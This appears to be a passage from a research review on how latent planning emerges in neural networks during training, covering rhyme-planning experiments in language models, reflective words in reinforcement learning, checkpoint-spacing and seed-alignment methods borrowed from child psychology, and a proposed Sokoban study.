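Differences between the tests may explain part of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme, which could hide a small contribution from the line itself. Maar and colleagues removed that push, so their test is probably more sensitive. But the difference they added may carry meaning as well as sound. Lines that end in "night", "light" or "bright" often share a subject, so a model may move towards that subject and end on one of those words without planning it. Both studies found stronger effects in larger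 models.

### What the line break contains and what the model uses

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether 14 models from three families contain information at the line break about the coming rhyme. Probes could detect it in the larger models. In the Gemma-3 family, a probe at the line break outperformed one at the first word of the next line by 11 percentage points in the 1-billion-parameter model and by 38 in the 27-billion-parameter model.

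They then ran each model on two versions of a line, one ending in "fright" and the other in "fear", and copied activations from the second run into the first. If the model continued the first version with "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear", it was using the copied activations. The table shows how often the rhyme changed when they copied the activations from every layer at one position.

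| Model | Copied at the last word of the first line | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, 1 billion | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3, 4 billion | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |

The first column is weak evidence of planning. Any model that rhymes has to use the last word of the line, and changing the activations at that word is much like changing the word itself. The same objection applies to most of the interventions by Maar and colleagues, which worked at the last word in all their models but had a pronounced effect at the line break in only a few.

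Only the largest Gemma-3 model relied on the line break. About halfway through its layers, the information that determined the rhyme moved from the last word to the line break. Copying the output of five attention heads reproduced about 90% of the effect of copying everything at the best layer. The largest Qwen3 and Llama models also had readable information about the rhyme at the line break but made almost no use of it there.

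These percentages come from only five pairs of lines. Ma and Rui recorded only whether the final rhyme changed, so they tested forward planning but not whether the words leading up to the rhyme adapted to it.

### Planning and improvising in one model

A model may plan ahead on one problem and improvise on the next. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) looked for this in Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion weights. They counted a feature as planning if it promoted a later token and if suppressing it removed that token and changed both the next token and some of the tokens in between.

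Given the carrot line, this model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature met the criteria. The features that promoted "habit" began to have an effect only just before the model wrote the word, so the model apparently improvised.

The researchers also examined 60 short programming tasks that the model could solve. They classified it as planning on 13 and improvising on 11, and did not classify it as either on the rest. In one task, the program had to sort pairs by their second item, which has index 1 in Python. When the model wrote the comma before the sorting rule, a feature for the later "1" was already active. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed.

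These criteria are easier to meet than they look. Once the bracket has closed, there is no place for the "1", so its disappearance adds little evidence. Some features also promoted several unrelated tokens and might have affected the comma for another reason.

Nainani and colleagues then compared the model before and after *instruction tuning*, which is further training in following requests. The *base model*, the version before this tuning, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only seven of the 13 planning tasks. If its six failures had fallen at random among the 24 tasks, all six would have been planning tasks only about 1.3% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the planning tasks may simply have been harder.

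The base model sometimes planned. One task required the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. In the base model, features for both the "2" and an incorrect minus sign were active, and the model wrote the wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote the correct one. They conclude that instruction tuning improved the selection of plans but did not create planning. Hanna and Ameisen's comparison is less clear, since the base versions of Qwen-3 did slightly better on "a" and "an", while the tuned versions did much better on "is" and "are".

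### Why model size is not a stage of training

A base model and its tuned version are two points in one training history, but models of different sizes have separate histories. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model did not develop from the 4-billion-parameter one, so the Qwen-3 results don't show that planned words went from absent to unreliable to dependable in any one model. Psychologists who compare four-year-olds with six-year-olds face a milder version of this problem, because four-year-olds do become six-year-olds.

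Differences between small and large finished models may not match the changes a single model goes through in training. A small model may lack room for a mechanism that a large one acquires early, and a large model may go through a stage that no finished small model shows. In Gemma-3, the effect of copying activations at the line break rises from 0% at 12 billion weights to 67% at 27 billion, but the ability could have appeared either suddenly or gradually while the larger model was training. Forward planning improves before backward planning as Qwen-3 models get larger, but the order in training could be different.

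Checkpoints could settle these questions. Rofin and colleagues explain that retraining a large model is so expensive that most research on models' inner workings uses only the finished version. They list several studies that use checkpoints, but these track the development of circuits, linguistic features and specialised attention heads, among other things, and not planned words. In one, Tigges and colleagues found that circuits for various tasks appeared after similar numbers of training steps in models of different sizes. If planning followed the same pattern, a small model would not resemble an earlier stage of a large one.

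Rofin and colleagues themselves followed small models throughout training. They distinguish three reasons why training might build a feature at a given position in a text:

- *Direct learning*: the feature helps to predict the next token.
- *Pre-caching*: later positions retrieve the feature through attention and use it for their own predictions.
- *Circuit sharing*: the feature is useful at other positions, and the network applies the same weights everywhere.

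The researchers trained each model once, then repeated the run with the same seed and data. At every step, they measured how far each of the three training signals moved a feature towards its value in the finished model. In a model trained on children's stories, grammatical features came mainly from direct learning. One feature, which recorded a passage's position in the story, began to depend on pre-caching partway through training. This suggests that the model had started to prepare information for later use, though not a planned word.

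The distinction may also explain why models learn "an accountant" more easily than a planned rhyme. A representation of "accountant" immediately helps predict "an", so direct learning can build it. At a line break, a representation of "rabbit" helps mainly with a word several words later, so it depends more on pre-caching. Hanna and Ameisen add that the training text supplies the correct "an" even when the model would have chosen "a", which may reduce the pressure to plan. Bachmann and Nagarajan described a similar problem in networks that learned to write out paths.

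### The "aha moment"

Researchers have closely followed a related behaviour through training, where a model interrupts its written reasoning to reconsider a step. This work shows how easily observers can mistake a rise in a behaviour's frequency for its first appearance. It is not evidence of latent planning, because the reasoning is visible in the output.

DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model by reinforcement learning, starting from a base model that had learned to predict text. Its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that reflective words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common during this training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. DeepSeek also reported an "aha moment", which *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) explains as the model becoming able to reconsider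 earlier text.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave R1-Zero's base model 500 mathematics questions and found that it wrote things like "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking" even before reinforcement learning. R1-Zero did so more often, but its reflective answers were not necessarily more accurate. Reinforcement learning may therefore have made reflective answers more common rather than introduced them. Similarly, children discovered the min strategy weeks before they began to use it more often.

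*From Emergence to Control* (2025) found spontaneous reflection in about 0.6% of a pretrained model's answers. At that rate, a researcher who read 100 answers would have about a 55% chance of seeing none. When researchers first see a rare behaviour therefore depends partly on how many answers they collect at each checkpoint.

R1-Zero's answers also got longer during training, which gives reflective words more chances to appear. Liu and colleagues found that the training method itself can encourage long wrong answers, because it divides the reward or penalty for an answer by the answer's length. A penalty of 1 works out to 0.01 per token for a wrong answer of 100 tokens, but only 0.001 per token for one of 1,000 tokens. So wrong answers can grow longer even if the model isn't reasoning any better.

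*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides the densest record, tracking how often the word "wait" appeared across the public checkpoints of the model OLMo-3. In the first stage of training, the rate was about 0.04 per 1,000 tokens. After a second stage, whose data included written reasoning, it was 4.03. Reinforcement learning then raised it from 4.9 to a peak of 17.0, before it fell to 12.4 by the end. A study that began with reinforcement learning would have missed the earlier increase.

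They also examined 18 reinforcement-learning runs that started from base models whose output lacked the word "wait". Accuracy on mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" remained nearly absent in 17 of the runs. A model can evidently learn to solve many more problems without showing this sign of reconsideration.

The word can also become more or less informative as it becomes more common. Kou and colleagues inserted arithmetic errors into partly written solutions and checked whether the model soon wrote "wait" or a similar expression. They measured how well these expressions distinguished errors from correct steps by

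d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is how often they follow an error, F is how often they follow a correct step, and z converts each rate to a position on the normal curve. As an invented example, if H rises from 30% to 60% while F rises from 10% to 20%, d′ increases from 0.76 to 1.09. The expressions have become a better signal of errors, although they also cause twice as many false alarms. In OLMo-3, reinforcement learning changed both in this direction.

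*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) reports that checkpoints of the earlier OLMo-2 models became better at pointing out errors as training progressed. On one programming task, the models seemed to learn to notice errors before they learned to correct them.

Researchers could run the "an accountant" test on OLMo-3's checkpoints in the same way. At each checkpoint, they would need to record how often the model writes "an" correctly, how often a feature for the planned noun is active, and how often suppressing that feature changes the article. The first checkpoint with a working plan might come long before the model regularly relies on such plans.

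## Which microgenetic methods carry over to training runs

Microgenetic researchers observe a learner often while it is changing, and testing a language model's checkpoints for planned words would borrow this practice. Siegler and Crowley also asked investigators to analyse every trial, and studies of children added other practices. Researchers have tried most of these practices on networks, but rarely to study planning.

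| Practice with children | Counterpart in a training run | Has anyone done it? |
|---|---|---|
| Observe often around the change | Save closely spaced checkpoints | Yes. Bush and colleagues tested 50 from one Sokoban run. |
| Classify every trial | Work out how the network handles each input | In finished models. Xu and colleagues sorted wrong answers by type, and Nainani and colleagues classified single programming tasks as planned or improvised. |
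| Align learners on first use | Align seeds on the checkpoint where a plan first affects behaviour | Apparently not. |
| Track frequency after discovery | At each checkpoint, count the inputs on which each strategy decides the output | For other strategies. Singh and colleagues followed two ways of labelling characters. |
| Test transfer | Give each checkpoint problems unlike those in training | Mostly in finished networks. Xu and colleagues used deeper graphs. |

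No study of planning seems to combine these practices. Bush and colleagues, for example, intervened only on the finished agent. Transfer tests on networks have also been narrower than those on children. In Siegler and Svetina's study, children who got better at completing patterns also improved at conservation tasks, which test whether a child understands that, say, pouring water into a taller glass doesn't change the amount. Xu and colleagues tested transfer with deeper graphs, which are the same task with more steps.

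### How closely to space checkpoints

Observations that are too far apart can make an unsteady change look like a single step. *Sampling Development* (Adolph and Robinson, 2011) describes daily records of 32 motor skills, such as sitting and standing, in 11 infants from birth to 17 months. Only 16% of the records showed a single step from always absent to always present. In the rest, the skill came and went, changing between 3 and 72 times. When the researchers discarded days to imitate weekly observation, 51% of these unsteady records looked like a single step. With monthly observation, 91% did.

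Planning could come and go between widely spaced checkpoints in the same way. Adolph and Robinson call choosing the interval between observations a chicken-and-egg problem, because investigators first need to know how fast the skill changes, and they need observations to find that out. They advise starting with widely spaced observations and adding more between the stable periods.

When a network changes between two checkpoints, researchers can return to the earlier one, repeat that part of the run and save more often. Researchers studying a child can't go back to observe the weeks they missed, so they can only use what they learned about the timing to study the next child. The network's repeated run may take a different course unless researchers kept the training program's other settings and the order of the data. This method can still miss an ability that appears and disappears between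 two of the original checkpoints, so it's worth also repeating a few stretches where nothing seemed to change.

### Twenty seeds that jump at different times

Following several learners creates a different problem. Suppose researchers train 20 networks that differ only in their random seeds. Each network's score on a planning test stays at 0.1 until it jumps to 0.9, and no two jump at the same training step.

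| Training steps | Networks that have jumped | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 4,000 | 3 | 0.22 |
| 6,000 | 7 | 0.38 |
| 8,000 | 13 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 17 | 0.78 |
| 12,000 | 19 | 0.86 |
| 14,000 | 20 | 0.90 |

The average climbs smoothly because each jump raises it by only 0.8/20, or 0.04. Someone who saw only the last column would think that planning develops gradually, although no network scores between 0.1 and 0.9. If the researchers line up the records so that every network's jump falls at time zero, the average is 0.1 at every checkpoint before the jump and 0.9 at every one after it.

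Psychologists noted the danger of group averages as early as the 1930s, according to *Slow or sudden*, a review of research on animal learning. Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, used alignment to study people learning to sort patterns into two categories by a simple rule. They lined up each person's record on the first block of six trials where that person got at least five right and then kept up that level. Average accuracy was about 55% before this point and 96% after it, and nearly all of the rise came between two consecutive blocks.

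Alignment can also make a jump appear where none happened. By definition, the block just before the criterion has to contain at least two errors. A learner whose true accuracy is already 90% will still make two or more errors in about 11% of six-trial blocks, and alignment selects those blocks. Smith and Ell demonstrated this with ALCOVE, a computer model that learns categories by gradient descent. Its aligned record seemed to show a jump, but when they froze the model's weights just before that point and tested it for another 100 blocks, its accuracy was already above 90%.

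In the human study, researchers could not pause learning to run more tests, so they used simulations to show that chance explained almost none of the jump. Researchers routinely freeze a neural network's weights, so they can test each checkpoint on thousands of problems, using one set to locate the jump and another to draw the curve.

Some seeds may never jump, so they can't be lined up with the others. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, deal with this by reporting both the share of runs that succeed and the average score of those runs. They trained small transformers of various sizes to add, with hundreds of seeds, and tested them on longer numbers than those used in training. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. As the networks got larger, the most common score jumped, but the share of successful runs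 mostly rose gradually. The study varied network size, not training length, but the same two measures would be useful at each checkpoint.

### What an average planning score of 0.6 means

An average over positions is ambiguous even for a single network. Take 100 Sokoban positions in which a network's plan and its heuristics recommend different moves. Let the planning score of a position be the probability that the network gives to the planned move, with the rest going to the heuristic one. Networks A and B both average 0.6:

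| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Planning score of each position | 1 in 60 positions, 0 in 40 | 0.6 in all 100 |
| Planned moves if the network picks at random according to its probabilities | 60 | About 60 |
| Planned moves if it always picks the likeliest | 60 | 100 |
| Effect of removing the plan | Score falls from 1 to 0 in 60 positions, no change in 40 | Score falls from 0.6 to 0 in all 100 |

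Network A plans in some positions and follows a heuristic in others, much as a child chooses between strategies. Network B combines the two in every position, like the transformers that blended several algorithms in each prediction. Removing the plan has an average effect of 0.6 in both networks, so even an intervention study can miss this difference if it reports only averages. The difference is visible in the scores and effects for individual positions.

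In real measurements, the score for a single position would contain some error, which could make network B's scores look scattered. Averaging scores over reflected and rotated versions of the same level would help, and Bush and colleagues made eight such versions of each of their hand-made levels. Researchers should also avoid sorting positions by a cut-off, because network B would appear to plan everywhere if any score above 0.5 counted as planning.

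Researchers can use the dip test to check whether scores form two groups. The test measures how far the scores depart from the closest distribution with a single peak. Zhao and colleagues used it on 80 versions of a language model, each with one layer reset at random before further training. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so the cut-off between right and wrong answers had not created them.

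A score of 0.6 could also mean that the plan covers only part of the problem. In a level with four boxes, the network might plan routes for the two nearest and use a heuristic for the others. Intervening on one box at a time would show which boxes the plan covers.

Researchers can also group examples whose losses change together during training. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) did this in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* and found breakthroughs on particular groups that didn't show in the smooth overall loss. If the loss fell suddenly on one group of Sokoban positions but not on the rest, researchers could look there first for the start of planning. They would still need interventions to find out whether the network had begun to plan in those positions or had learned a new heuristic for them.

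### How checkpoints differ from children

Researchers can repeat a test on a checkpoint as often as they like because, unlike a child, who may change by taking the test, the checkpoint doesn't learn from it while its weights stay fixed. They do need to clear the memory of a network like the Sokoban agent between levels.

Researchers who train neural networks can also retrain a model from the same checkpoint with one thing changed. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Chen and colleagues used this kind of control over training to study grammar in language models. The models suddenly develop an internal representation of sentence structure, and their grasp of grammar improves soon afterwards. Chen and colleagues changed when the representation developed and confirmed that it led to the improvement. Psychologists may be able to bring a child's discovery forward, for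 example with challenge problems, but they can't see what the same child would have done without that help.

Children are easier to study in other respects. Psychologists can ask them how they solved a problem, and trust their reports because the reports predict solution times. A Sokoban network cannot report how it chose a move, and a language model's report may have little to do with its own computation, because the model learned from text how people describe their methods. Researchers could test a model's reports by checking whether they predict the effects of interventions, but until a model passes such a test, its reports are poor evidence. Solution times usually do not help either, since a transformer performs the same number of steps before each token or move whatever strategy it uses.

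Children also vary more than networks, even on the same problem. With fixed weights and the same starting memory, a network's behaviour can vary only between inputs, or because the program picks each output at random according to the network's probabilities. An early random choice can change later computation in a language model, where the chosen word becomes part of the input, but not in a chess network that chooses a single move. A strategy's frequency is therefore mainly the share of inputs on which the network uses it, which depends on the inputs researchers choose. They should use the same positions throughout training, especially in reinforcement learning, where an agent that plays better also reaches different positions.

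Children and networks may differ most in how they select a strategy. SCADS, a simulation of children's arithmetic, chooses between strategies based on how fast and accurate each has been. Gradient descent keeps no such records and adjusts all the weights together to reduce the error, so two mechanisms can share parts or contribute to the same answer. It also puts little pressure on the network to save effort, unless the task penalizes effort, as Sokoban does for every move. Even if heuristics and planning rose and fell in a network in the overlapping waves Siegler describes, this would not be evidence for his explanation of the pattern.

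The small networks that learned to use colour often switched as suddenly as people did. Smith and Ell's claim that gradient descent can't produce the kind of sudden learning they found in people is therefore too broad for modern networks. They tested ALCOVE and one other model, both of which learn gradually. Suddenness alone can't show whether a network learns as a person does.

### Whether training histories are necessary

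This work is worthwhile only if researchers can learn something from a network's history that they can't learn from the finished network. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models learn, is a prominent advocate of studying training histories. She told Quanta Magazine (2025) that "nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent", the usual training method, echoing the biologist Theodosius Dobzhansky's remark that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution.

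In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Saphra argued against "creationism", which here means explaining a finished network without considering how it developed. Some of what researchers find inside a network may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, because it was useful earlier in training but no longer is. An explanation that gives such a feature a current purpose may sound convincing but be wrong.

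The essay gives an example from Saphra's own research, in which text classifiers trained with different seeds fell into clusters that differed in how well they handled new kinds of text. Saphra and colleagues suspected that some runs were trapped in the worse cluster, but those runs might just have been slower to leave it. The finished classifiers alone could not have settled this. Checkpoints showed that the networks most central to either cluster became more firmly attached to it as training continued, although some others did move to the better one.

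Biderman and colleagues describe an example of a vestigial feature. Some neurons in image classifiers respond mainly to one kind of object, so studying them seemed a promising way to understand a network. Leavitt and Morcos then found that these neurons harm performance, and Ranadive and colleagues explained why by showing that they are a remnant of early training.

Advocates of *developmental interpretability*, such as Hoogland and colleagues, who tracked the local learning coefficient, have a general programme of understanding a network's internal structure by studying how it forms. Barez and colleagues separate two aims of such work. One is to explain how mechanisms form and change, and the other is to use those changes to understand the model itself. The first aim requires observations from training, so the disagreement is over the second.

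There is a good case that studying the finished network is enough for that purpose. People use the finished network, and its safety depends on what it computes now. Taufeeque and colleagues worked out most of the Sokoban planning mechanism from one agent's final weights and confirmed parts of it by altering them. Even the essay in The Gradient accepts that causal claims require interventions and that some simple claims need no training history. Researchers also often have to understand the finished mechanism before they know what to look for earlier in training, as Nanda and colleagues did with modular addition.

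Biderman and colleagues also discuss a practical objection, that AI companies are deploying models now, so safety researchers may do more good by correcting finished models than by waiting for a theory of training. Biderman and colleagues agree that such corrections are often necessary, but argue that they often fail and leave the source of the problem in place. They add that a training history allows developers to intervene before a bad tendency takes hold. This benefit is still hypothetical for planning, since nobody has shown that knowing when a network begins to plan makes it easier to control what it plans for.

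Researchers need training checkpoints to find out when planning began and what it replaced. To find out whether the finished network plans, they should intervene on it; its training history adds little. Intervention is also the best way to test whether the network still uses a plan that a probe detects, though checkpoints may explain why the plan is there.

### A study of when planning begins

The Sokoban agent is the best subject for a first study, because researchers understand its planning mechanism and can afford to train it many times. One design would combine the five practices as follows:

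1. Train 20 agents with different seeds for 50 million moves each. Save a checkpoint every million moves, with everything needed to repeat the run from there.
2. Prepare 1,000 new starting positions where a good solution and a simple heuristic, such as "push the nearest box onto the nearest target", call for different first pushes within five moves. Use eight rotated and reflected versions of each.
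3. At every checkpoint, train new probes on other levels. Then play five moves from each position under three conditions: with the agent unaltered, with the directions that encode its plan removed from its memory, and with random directions of the same size removed. The agent always makes its most probable move.
4. On half of the positions, find the first of three consecutive checkpoints where removing the plan changes the first push at least five percentage points more often than removing random directions. Call this the onset. Use the other half of the positions for all later measurements.
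5. Repeat the million moves on either side of the onset, saving a checkpoint every 50,000 moves.
6. Align the agents on their onsets, and report separately how many never reached one.
7. Test the same checkpoints on larger boards and on levels with more boxes.

The third step requires 20 × 50 × 1,000 × 8 × 3 × 5 = 120 million moves, compared with a billion for training the agents, so it is practical to test every checkpoint.

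The aligned records would show whether a plan becomes readable before it affects behaviour. If probes could usually read it several million moves before the onset, probes alone would date the start of planning too early. If the plan became readable and began to affect behaviour at the same checkpoint, even with the closer spacing, there would be no sign of a long period of hidden preparation.

If early attempts to change the agent's pushes failed, the probes might only have found the wrong directions. To check, researchers could copy the agent's whole memory from a similar level that requires a different first push into the original level. If the agent then made that different push, its memory would already be guiding its behaviour in a way the probes had missed. But the copied memory would also contain information about the other board, so this test alone could not show that a plan was responsible.

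The onset would show only that a plan influences the agent. At each checkpoint, researchers could test whether the agent also evaluates its plans by putting a wall across the planned route and seeing whether the plan changes before the agent moves. If plans still went through walls for the first few million moves after the onset, the agent would at first be looking ahead without planning in the strict sense.

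Retraining could then test whether the plan causes the agent to improve. Researchers could train several copies of each agent from two million moves before the onset, continually removing the plan's directions from memory. In other copies, they would remove random directions. They would stop after five million moves. If the agent needs the plan to solve levels with long corridors, the first group should learn to solve them later than the second. Researchers would have to keep training new probes throughout, because the agent might learn to store its plan elsewhere.

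Finally, the agent's pushes could show what happened to its old strategy. Suppose the agent pushes the nearest box before the onset of planning and follows its plan afterwards. If removing the plan from a much later checkpoint makes the agent push the nearest box again, the heuristic has survived alongside planning. If the agent instead pushes boxes at random or stands still, training has probably dismantled the heuristic or reused its parts to build the plan.
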